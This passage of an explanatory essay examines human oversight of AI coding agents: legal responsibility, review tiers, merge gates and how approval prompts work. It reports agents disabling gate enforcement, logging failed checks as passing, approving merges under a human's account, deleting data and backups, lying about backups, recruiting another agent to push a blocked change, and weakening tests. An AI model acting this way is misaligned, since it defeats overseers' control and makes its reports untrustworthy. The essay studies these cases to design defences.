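The fintech startup in *Who Approved This?* had similar trouble with its merge gate. One script recorded failed checks as passing, and agents switched off the gate's enforcement around individual merges. The technical lead later searched GitHub's records to see whether each change had another account's approval and a passing check on the exact version merged. In the weeks when the team was supposed to follow that rule, 24 of 332 merges lacked one or both.

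Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that their case covers only one operator, who helped design the system she was describing, and doesn't show that her method led to fewer defects. The reviewing agents also belonged to the same model family as the agent that wrote the code. But the case suggests that people can keep meaningful control without reading code if they can check results directly. For a backup, that would mean restoring it to a spare machine and looking for last week's appointments, instead of trusting a green status light.

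### When machines find more than people can handle

Automated checks also produce findings that somebody has to judge. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. In October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand, and it called its human capacity to validate findings the bottleneck.

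By early November, Anthropic's ledger held 37,966 findings. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Since the beginning of September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, which is misleadingly low because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. It is fairer to divide the fixes by the 5,083 findings in those two groups, which gives about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers, and notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The ledger therefore doesn't measure what the whole project has achieved, but it does show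 people falling behind at two stages, when Anthropic validates the findings and when maintainers repair the code.

Supporters of full automation could reasonably answer that agents should both validate reported flaws and repair them. Validation seems easier to delegate, since an agent can often prove that a flaw is real by attacking a test copy. Repair is harder to delegate while models still produce patches that pass the tests without fixing the cause, as Mierczuk and colleagues describe. Even if every report comes with a finished patch, which saves the maintainer some writing, the maintainer still has just as much to judge.

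## Who is responsible when AI-written software causes harm?

Some flaws will get past both the automated checks and the people who judge their findings. Suppose the online shop's agents release a password-reset page whose links are easy to guess, and a thief takes over 200 accounts and orders goods on customers' saved cards. Asking who is responsible could mean any of four things:

1. Who caused the harm? The agent wrote the faulty code, the thief exploited it, and the developer who asked for the page in one vague line contributed too.
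2. Who had the duty to prevent it? This might be the head of engineering, if the job includes making sure that releases are safe.
3. Who is answerable for it? An answerable person has to explain their decisions and accept blame or a penalty if the explanation isn't good enough.
4. Who pays for it? Usually the company or its insurer does, even if one employee made the mistake.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in 1968. His example was a sea captain who is responsible for the passengers' safety, blames storms for the loss of the ship and then faces a court.

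At present, an AI agent can cause harm but cannot be held responsible for it. The shop can give an agent the task of looking for guessable links, but nobody can hold the agent to that task as a duty, because it has no legal standing, owns nothing and loses nothing if it fails. The agent can produce an explanation, but the explanation may be unreliable, as the Replit agent's false statements about backups show.

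An AI agent lacks the legal status that allows a company to be held responsible. A company isn't human either, but the law treats it as a legal person, so it can own property, defend a lawsuit and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, but the EU never created one. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

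### What European law requires

None of the three relevant EU laws requires a person to approve AI-written code. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to regulating how companies develop software, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, according to the definition reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. A company is therefore still the manufacturer even if AI agents write all of its code.

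Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, take care when they include third-party components, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. An annex requires effective and regular security tests and reviews, but doesn't specify whether people or machines must carry them out. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

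Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale. A manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. The Act doesn't define awareness, so if the shop's monitoring agent detects an attack on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, it is unclear when the 24 hours began.

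The shop's website probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes websites that don't support the functions of a product. A mobile app would count as a product, along with the shop's server software that the app needs. The Act could therefore cover the same reset code when customers reach it through the app, but not when they use only the website.

The nearest thing to a human sign-off is a declaration, signed on the manufacturer's behalf, that the product meets the security requirements. The signature covers the product, not each change to it. A later update matters here if it is a "substantial modification", meaning it affects compliance with those requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. An unattended pipeline would need to recognise such updates before releasing them.

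The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for damage and treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market on or after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

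Careful review may prevent a defect, but it is not in itself a defence. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that its own reviewer missed the defect isn't enough. This defence should become harder to use as AI gets better at finding vulnerabilities.

A company's records can also affect whether it is held liable. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut either presumption, which is easier if it has kept logs of what its agents did.

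The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The shop's customers probably couldn't use it to recover the stolen money, and would have to rely on their banks, their contracts or other laws. PocketOS and Lemkin couldn't have used it either, because the agents deleted business data. But if a coding agent erased a hobbyist's family photographs, the company that sells the agent might be liable for selling a defective product.

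The third law, the EU AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

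Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally apply to coding agents, because writing ordinary software isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. If an agent writes a program that ranks job applicants, the employer must be able to oversee the ranking, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve the agent's code. It does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

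Rules for specific sectors can go further. Kang describes a 2025 Bank of Thailand policy that requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI for functions such as approving credit. He infers that the requirement also covers agents that write the code behind those functions. The inference is reasonable, because an agent that changes the threshold for loans affects every later loan application.

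Supporters of full automation could welcome the European approach, since it makes companies liable for harm and mostly lets them choose how to prevent it. This works best when a company bears the full cost of its mistakes. But the Product Liability Directive excludes much of the harm that insecure software causes, so the threat of paying damages may be too weak to make companies careful.

### The United States and the terms of coding tools

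The United States has no general federal law that requires a person to approve code or makes software companies pay for every defect. Customers usually rely on their contracts, which tend to limit what they can recover. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about when software counts as a product. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies with unreasonably weak security. However, it judges a company's practices as a whole and has no rule requiring a human to read each change.

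A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. If the shop's customers sued in California, the shop couldn't avoid liability by pointing out that no employee had decided to release the page.

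The shop would also find it hard to pass the cost on to the company that sold it the agent. In their 2025 versions, the terms of the main coding tools made the customer responsible for checking the output:

- GitHub's terms for Copilot left the customer with all responsibility for their code, including any suggestions they accepted.
- Anthropic's commercial terms made the customer responsible for judging whether output suited its purpose, and where human review was appropriate.
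- OpenAI's consumer terms similarly told users to evaluate output, with human review as appropriate. They capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

For somebody paying $20 a month, that cap is $240. These companies also offered to defend business customers against some copyright claims over the output, but made no comparable promise about security flaws.

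The terms require customers to evaluate everything an agent produces but don't make this practical, and a vendor can still advertise the same agent as able to work unattended for hours. Under the European directive, a contract can't restrict an injured person's right to compensation, so the cap wouldn't protect a vendor from a valid claim over those family photographs.

### How open-source projects assign responsibility

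Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so a harmed user can rarely get compensation from the project. European law largely preserves this protection. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts people who only contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. A company that builds the code into its own commercial product takes on the liability. Within a project, being responsible for a change mostly means having to check it and answer questions about it later.

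The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has one of the clearest rules. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. Contributors use that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the code is safe, but the AI rule also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant may find a bug, write a fix and test it, but must never send anything itself.

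The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they treated human accountability as non-negotiable and didn't want purely machine-generated submissions. They also wanted contributors to disclose their use of AI. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on AI-assisted changes.

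The tag didn't work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. In October 2026 the maintainers decided to drop it. The current rules no longer mention the tag, but the human submitter's duties remain.

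LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that people will no longer be able to tell whether AI-written code introduced a serious defect. That is a loss for anyone studying what causes defects, although the tag was already a poor record because many contributors omitted it. The loss matters less for accountability, because a named person is still responsible for the change, whichever tool they used. The post also quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change, and suggest that contributors explain this in the covering message rather than the permanent record.

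Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes restrictions on AI tools and expects contributors to understand what they are doing. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) describes a set of ten changes for which Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests under Torvalds's direction. Other reviewers then found a race condition. Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, so requiring submitters to understand their code doesn't remove the need for someone else to review it.

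The QEMU project, which develops a program that imitates computer hardware, reached the opposite conclusion from the same certificate. In 2025 it adopted a policy of declining contributions it believed contained AI-generated content. Its maintainers argued that the copyright status of such content was unsettled, so contributors couldn't credibly certify that they had the right to submit it. Because this objection concerns ownership, better code wouldn't resolve it.

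Project policies more often allow AI-assisted contributions than refuse them outright. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. In their own survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers wanted to know who would maintain an agent's change once it was merged, which is important because a person's sign-off means more if they will still be there when the code breaks.

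### When the named person becomes a scapegoat

A named approver can also be a convenient person to blame. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

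In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator had been distracted by a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of operators. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had created a job that depended on staying attentive while the car usually drove itself, which people do badly.

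Software companies are also tempted to blame the human involved. Amazon, for example, attributed the Kiro interruption to user error. If a company can close an investigation by finding the person who clicked "approve", it has less reason to ask why the agent could do so much damage. Employers usually pay for harm that employees cause through carelessness at work, so the approver probably won't have to compensate customers but could still lose their job and reputation.

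This is a good argument against nominal approval, but it doesn't rule out holding a named person responsible for a change. That is fair if the person had the authority to stop the change, enough understanding and time to judge it, and access to what the agent did. The EU AI Act includes some of these conditions, requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

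Consider a junior developer at the shop who has to approve 50 agent changes a day:

| Condition | What the developer has | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A button that rejects the change | Freedom to use it, if managers complain about delays or a senior colleague can overrule the decision |
| Understanding | General programming knowledge | Enough experience to recognise an unsafe login or payment change |
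| Time | 9.6 minutes per change in an eight-hour day | Breaks, meetings and any other work |
| Access | The finished code and test results | The instructions the agent received, the commands it ran and the checks it skipped |

Lack of time alone probably prevents the developer from approving the changes carefully. At 300 lines an hour, the developer can read 48 lines in the 9.6 minutes available for each change. If the average change has 200 lines, reading all 50 changes would take more than 33 hours.

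Some mistakes would get through even if every change were short. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious flaw, and the developer catches 54% of these, the rate Braz and colleagues found among reviewers told to look for security problems. Over 220 working days, the developer would approve 11,000 changes, including about 50 with serious flaws. The shop could blame the developer for any one of those 50 approvals, although the workload made some of them almost inevitable.

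The developer should still answer for their own conduct, such as approving a change without opening it, ignoring a failed check or claiming to have tested something they hadn't. But whoever set the quota of 50 a day should answer for flaws that a conscientious developer with that workload would probably have missed. If the developer warned that the workload was unmanageable and managers kept it anyway, the case against the managers is stronger.

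A company could try to escape responsibility by making sure that no employee meets these conditions. It helps to separate being answerable for harm from paying for it. The company can owe compensation even if no employee deserves blame, and the people who chose to run the pipeline that way can be answerable for that choice.

Before anything goes wrong, a company can check whether its approvers meet the conditions. Kang proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the agent's output, to detect people who have started approving by habit. Those records could be used as evidence against a careless developer, but months of two-minute approvals would also show that managers had the information they needed to reduce the workload.

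## Which decisions should stay with a person, and how can a pipeline enforce them?

A junior developer with 50 approvals a day can't review them all properly, but most of the 50 probably don't need a person. Under graduated oversight, riskier changes get more human checking. A change is riskier if it could do more harm, is harder to undo, involves code that attackers can reach more easily, or is unlike anything the team has released before. Novelty matters because tests and monitoring mostly cover problems that somebody has already encountered. At the online shop, a new button colour is low-risk on every count, while a new way to reset passwords could harm every customer and attackers can reach it from anywhere.

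### Rules for sorting changes

Kang's three tiers, proposed in June 2026 for banks and other regulated companies, are one version of this. A person approves both the agent's approach and the deployment in tier 1, only the deployment in tier 2, and nothing in advance in tier 3. To choose a tier, a program rates each task on its regulatory importance, how directly customers use the code, whether the company can undo the change, and how sensitive the data is. It then works down a list and stops at the first rule that applies:

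1. A regulator requires human oversight of this function: tier 1.
2. Customers use the code directly: tier 2.
3. The code affects customers indirectly, and the change either involves personal data or is irreversible: tier 2.
4. The program isn't confident in its ratings: tier 1.
5. The code connects to a function covered by rule 1: tier 1 for a direct link, tier 2 for a distant one.
6. Anything else: tier 3.

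Rules 4 and 5 are safeguards, but rule 2 comes before them. As a result, when the program's confidence is low, an internal tool goes to tier 1 but a page that customers use goes only to tier 2. This contradicts Kang's claim that raising a task's risk never lowers its tier. Moving rules 4 and 5 above rule 2 would fix the problem.

A more important gap for coding agents is that irreversibility doesn't affect Kang's ratings of purely internal code, so an agent could permanently delete an internal database without anyone's approval. The ratings also leave out novelty and exposure to attackers.

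Nobody has tried the system on real work, and Kang had not yet done a planned survey of five to eight practitioners. Kang calculates that the tiers would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, but the inputs are assumptions. In the middle case, 70% of the work runs at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%, which averages 91%. Kang acknowledges that the system fails if the ratings are wrong and the program assigns them high confidence.

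### Five changes at the shop

With exposure and novelty added, the tiers might work like this:

| Change | Main risk | Human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the help page | Very little | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Update a library | The new version may contain a flaw or an attacker's code | None for a small update to an approved library; a person approves a new library or a major version |
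| Change how login works | One flaw could expose every account | Two people review the code for security problems, and one approves the release |
| Delete a database | The data may be gone for good | A person approves that exact deletion, which takes effect only after a delay |
| Change the pipeline's own rules | Every later change gets weaker checks | Two people approve; agents may propose the change but can't apply it |

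The pipeline has to sort changes by what they do, because their descriptions can mislead. A pull request titled "fix typo" might rename a setting that the login page needs.

For libraries, OWASP suggests blocking packages below a minimum age and being suspicious of any created in the past 30 days. A minimum age could also apply to new versions, since the wait gives others time to discover a malicious one. But the wait also delays security fixes, so someone needs the authority to waive it.

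The pipeline's rules are the easiest of the five to underestimate. A change that removes a required test affects everything merged afterwards, including the login code, but Kang's examples put work on build pipelines in tier 3 because it is internal and easy to reverse. OWASP warns of the same risk with the standing instruction files that agents read, because anyone who can edit one can influence all the code the agent writes from then on.

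### What sorting saves and what it can miss

If the shop's agents submit 60 changes a day and a person spends 20 minutes on each, review takes 60 × 20 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 reviewer-hours, a day. If only six of those changes are high-risk, reviewers could spend 45 minutes on each of the six and 20 minutes on each change in a random 10% sample of the other 54. Daily review would then take (6 × 45) + (5.4 × 20) = 378 minutes, or 6.3 reviewer-hours.

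The numbers are illustrative, but 60 changes a day is realistic. Honeycomb, a software company, merged about 74 changes into its main codebase on a peak weekday in April 2026, up from about 30 in early 2025.

The saving depends on sorting changes correctly. Meta uses a machine-learning model to score every change for its risk of causing an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes are not flagged.

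To see what that could cost the shop, take 100 changes that each contain a serious security flaw and that all belong in the high-risk group. Assume that reviewers find 12% of flaws in an ordinary review and 54% when they are looking for security problems, as in the experiment by Braz and colleagues:

| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours a day | Flawed changes found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review of all 60 changes | 20 | 12 |
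| 45-minute security review of all 60 | 45 | 54 |
| Tiers, with perfect sorting | 6.3 | 54 |
| Tiers, with 92% of risky changes sorted correctly | 6.3 | 50 |
| Tiers, with 60% sorted correctly | 6.3 | 33 |

The 92% comes from the web-hosting company Vercel. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a classifier that labels 92% of security changes high-risk. A classifier can usually catch more of the risky changes by flagging more changes overall, so the shop might not reach 92% if it flags only six changes in 60.

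With the 60% rate, tiers find 21 fewer flawed changes than perfect sorting would. The random sample hardly helps, because it includes only about four of the 40 missorted changes, and those get an ordinary review. The tiers still find nearly three times as many flaws as an ordinary review of everything, in a third of the time. They find more only because reviewers who are told to look for security problems catch 54% of the flaws instead of 12%, and a team could give that instruction without adopting tiers.

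The sample is more useful for measuring how often the sorting is wrong. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends a separate check on the sorting. One such check is a fixed list of folders, such as those for login, payments and the pipeline's settings, where every change counts as high-risk regardless of how it is classified.

### Two companies that let software approve changes

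Meta's system, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. A change from an AI agent has to pass several checks. RADAR first excludes some code, such as open-source projects and code covered by US financial-reporting law. The change's risk score must then be low enough. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change and must put every part of it in a safe category, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. RADAR waits a set time before merging approved changes, so a person can still reject them.

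Meta also keeps a record for each recurring type of agent task. To qualify for automatic merging, a type needs few reversals and 60 days without an incident. Two identical changes can therefore get different treatment if one comes from a task type with a worse record.

Meta's engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. This is weak evidence about whether human review would have helped, because RADAR handles the changes that already looked safest. Meta later loosened one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say safety did not decline. But they report incident rates only for all the changes together, so a modest rise after the threshold moved might not be visible.

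Vercel has a better comparison group. After its classifier began approving low-risk changes, 671 merged without human review and the company reversed none of them. It reversed two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. At that rate, we would expect about 2.6 reversals among the 671, so the difference could easily be chance. Changes are also reversed only when somebody notices a problem, and people might not notice that a page reveals who shops there.

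The only change that caused an incident during Vercel's trial altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

Vercel treats changes to tests as low-risk, whereas Meta bars automated tasks whose names contain words such as "test", so that a person stays involved in changes to its testing systems. Meta's rule seems safer because agents sometimes weaken tests to get their code through. Vercel's classifier also labels a change low-risk when it finds no evidence of danger, while Kang's rules are meant to send doubtful cases to a person.

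### Building the gate

Once the sorting sends a change to a person, the pipeline has to make that person's decision impossible to skip. For the login change, the gate could work like this:

1. The agent works under its own account, with a credential that expires when the task ends. It can add code to its own branch and open a pull request, but it can't write directly to the main code, reach production or change the gate's settings.
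2. The hosting platform protects the main branch, so code can enter only through a pull request that meets the gate's conditions.
3. The required tests run on the latest version of the change. Git, the system that tracks the code, calculates an identifier for each version from its contents and history, so changing a single character produces a new identifier.
4. A person who neither wrote the code nor gave the agent the task approves that version. If anyone adds code afterwards, the platform cancels the approval and the tests run again.
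5. The merge goes ahead only if the approval and the passing tests both carry the identifier of the latest version.
6. After an authorised person approves the release, a separate deployment service carries it out with a credential that the agent never holds.

Two changes can each pass their tests and still break something when combined. To catch this, a merge queue tests each change together with the ones ahead of it.

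Requiring one approval for a pull request doesn't guarantee that a person gives it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let approvals from GitHub's AI reviewer count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. Giving agents separate accounts isn't enough, because a GitHub account that can open pull requests can also approve other people's. *Who Approved This?* recommends listing only people as code owners and requiring approval from one of them.

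An agent may also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an agent that investigates faults at Anthropic. It could read production logs, write documents and post messages, but not change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate stopped the change. So when a company decides what an agent may do, it has to consider what other agents would do at that agent's request.

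A merge gate doesn't cover commands that an agent runs directly. For the database deletion, the storage service should impose a delay, like the 48 hours Railway now allows, and show the approver which environment the data belongs to. The shop should keep backups under an account that the agent's credentials can't access, since at PocketOS the ordinary backups disappeared along with the data.

The log should record which agent acted, which person decided, which version they approved and every change to the gate's settings. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the log. An agent's note that a person agreed is weak evidence, so the approval has to come from an account or device that no agent can use.

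### When the record can't show who decided

The fintech startup in *Who Approved This?* had much of this gate in place, but its agents used people's accounts. The company makes credit analysis software and was preparing for SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects customer data. Its technical lead, who wrote the study, examined all 786 pull requests merged over the twelve weeks ending in October 2026 and compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. At least 657 of the pull requests appeared to involve agents.

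From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main code (excluding routine updates by a dependency bot) had an approval from another account and a passing test on the exact version merged, as the gate required. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. In 57 of these, markers showed that an agent had also helped write the change. An auditor would think two people had been involved, though possibly no person had looked at the code.

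The lead made some of these decisions personally and had an agent submit them, but left others entirely to agents, and kept no record of which was which. The other 192 approvals came from engineers' accounts, but at least one engineer also used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked their findings before deciding whether to approve.

The records also left out conditions that reviewers attached to their approvals. One engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody first fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. Reviewers who want something fixed before a merge need to request changes and withhold approval until the fix is done.

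The gate also didn't cover every branch. An agent merged seven connected pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, and on six of them the required test hadn't started. The platform allowed this because it protected only the main and production branches. In this case, the combined change still needed a new approval and a passing test before entering the main code.

The study's remedies are to give each agent role its own account, accept required approvals only from human code owners, and let only people change the gate. The team should also log every change to the gate's settings and regularly recheck past merges against the records. Written instructions had proved unreliable. Of 45 corrections the team had given its agents as standing rules, 35 had no technical control to enforce them.

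Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the lead's account, and the proposed accounts and approval rule were untested. The study covered one three-person team and was done by the person who managed the other two, with transcripts only from the lead's computer. The 27% isn't a rate to expect elsewhere, but any company whose agents share people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

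### Approving every action or setting limits in advance

An agent may run hundreds of commands to produce one pull request, so reviewing every command is much harder than reviewing every merge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't show carelessness. For a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89%.

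Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run longer. Paid testers may also care less about a test project than about their own data. But the gap is large, and repeated warnings usually produce this kind of decline over a session. The classifier's 11% miss rate is also far too high if one of the missed commands deletes the customer database.

Approval requests can also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information, with some reports in both groups. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but runs whatever code that file contains.

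Better approval requests would help somewhat. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the system's own warning before the agent's explanation, because an agent can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. Each request should also have its own identifier, so that a click can't approve one the person never saw. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends showing clearly whether an action is reversible and letting users reject a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a volume probably doesn't want it to find another way to delete the data.

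The alternative is to set limits before the agent starts. A sandbox is an environment that restricts the agent to certain files and network connections, so most actions inside it need no approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. But sandboxes need upkeep, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

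*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes three steps for handling actions that reach outside the sandbox. The system first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and refers everything else to a person. At the shop, the forbidden list could include deleting production data and editing the gate, and the safe list could include running tests.

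People don't always set useful limits, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action blocked about 60% of those seven. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

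The rules did worse because most of them left the decision for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The participants were consumers using an assistant, so the result may not carry over to developers. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the result suggests that a limit set in advance protects people mainly when it leaves no decision for later.

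### How to test whether reviewers are paying attention

If a company tests its reviewers with planted flaws, the flaws should resemble real ones, such as a password reset link that never expires. The pipeline must block a planted change even if the reviewer approves it. If the test involves approving an action rather than a code change, it should use a command that the system will never run.

The tests need to happen during normal work. A reviewer will probably do better on a single suspicious change on a quiet morning than on the fortieth change of the day, as the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests. Some of the test changes should be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. Reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when.

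Planting a few flaws can show that review is very poor, but it can't measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 11 of 20, the estimate is 55%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 34% to 74%. If they catch 55 of 100, the range narrows to 45–64%. A small team would need months to collect that many results, so it may do better to pool them across reviewers and look for types of flaw that everyone misses. Pooling also makes it harder to use the results against individuals whose workload was the real problem.

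Clinton says Anthropic's security team tests its AI reviewers similarly, by trying to get malicious changes past them. New AI reviewers start in a trial mode where people must approve their comments. People also read a sample of automatic approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. This should catch more missorted changes than the shop's random sample.

Review times and comment counts are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A two-minute approval may be fine for a two-line change, and a reviewer can comment on code without having understood it. At the fintech startup, one engineer said that re-approving an unchanged pull request after a routine update took "close to zero effort". That was sensible, but it would look careless in the statistics.

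### What oversight costs

Critics say that gates slow delivery and turn into box-ticking. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that companies lose the speed they gain from agents if they keep their old approvals and handovers. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in Computer Weekly's *How AI code generation is pushing DevSecOps to machine speed*, 85% of respondents felt that security hindered software releases. Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that they promise will remove the delay, and the survey measured only opinion.

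Vercel's figures are more persuasive. When every change needed human approval, changes took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Reviewers approved over half of the changes without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. The company called its mandatory review "theater". A reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments, but few teams would accept waiting a day for a review that takes five minutes.

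Both complaints apply most strongly to gates that treat every change alike. When Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, the remaining reviews seem to have improved. The average wait fell to 10.9 hours, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%, though the classifier's warning comments may have prompted some of these concerns.

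But quick approvals remained almost as common. Vercel counted 11.9% of approvals for high-risk changes as rubber stamps, compared with 12.4% before, even though reviewers now handled about five changes a week instead of 13. Too much work therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Other estimates of the delay are rough. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a delay can't shrink by more than 100%. They also report a more plausible 35% reduction in the time changes spend in review. At the fintech startup, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours once the gate applied, but the number of merges per week nearly tripled. The team changed its testing and worked through a backlog in the same weeks, so neither increase can be attributed to the gate.

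For the shop, the illustrative tiers take 6.3 reviewer-hours a day, most of one person's job. That time is easy to justify for login and payment changes if reviewers find half the flaws, but hard if they find only one in ten. If a gate's reviewers keep missing planted flaws even with a light workload, the shop should change who reviews or what they check, because the gate adds delay and requires a sign-off but provides very little protection.
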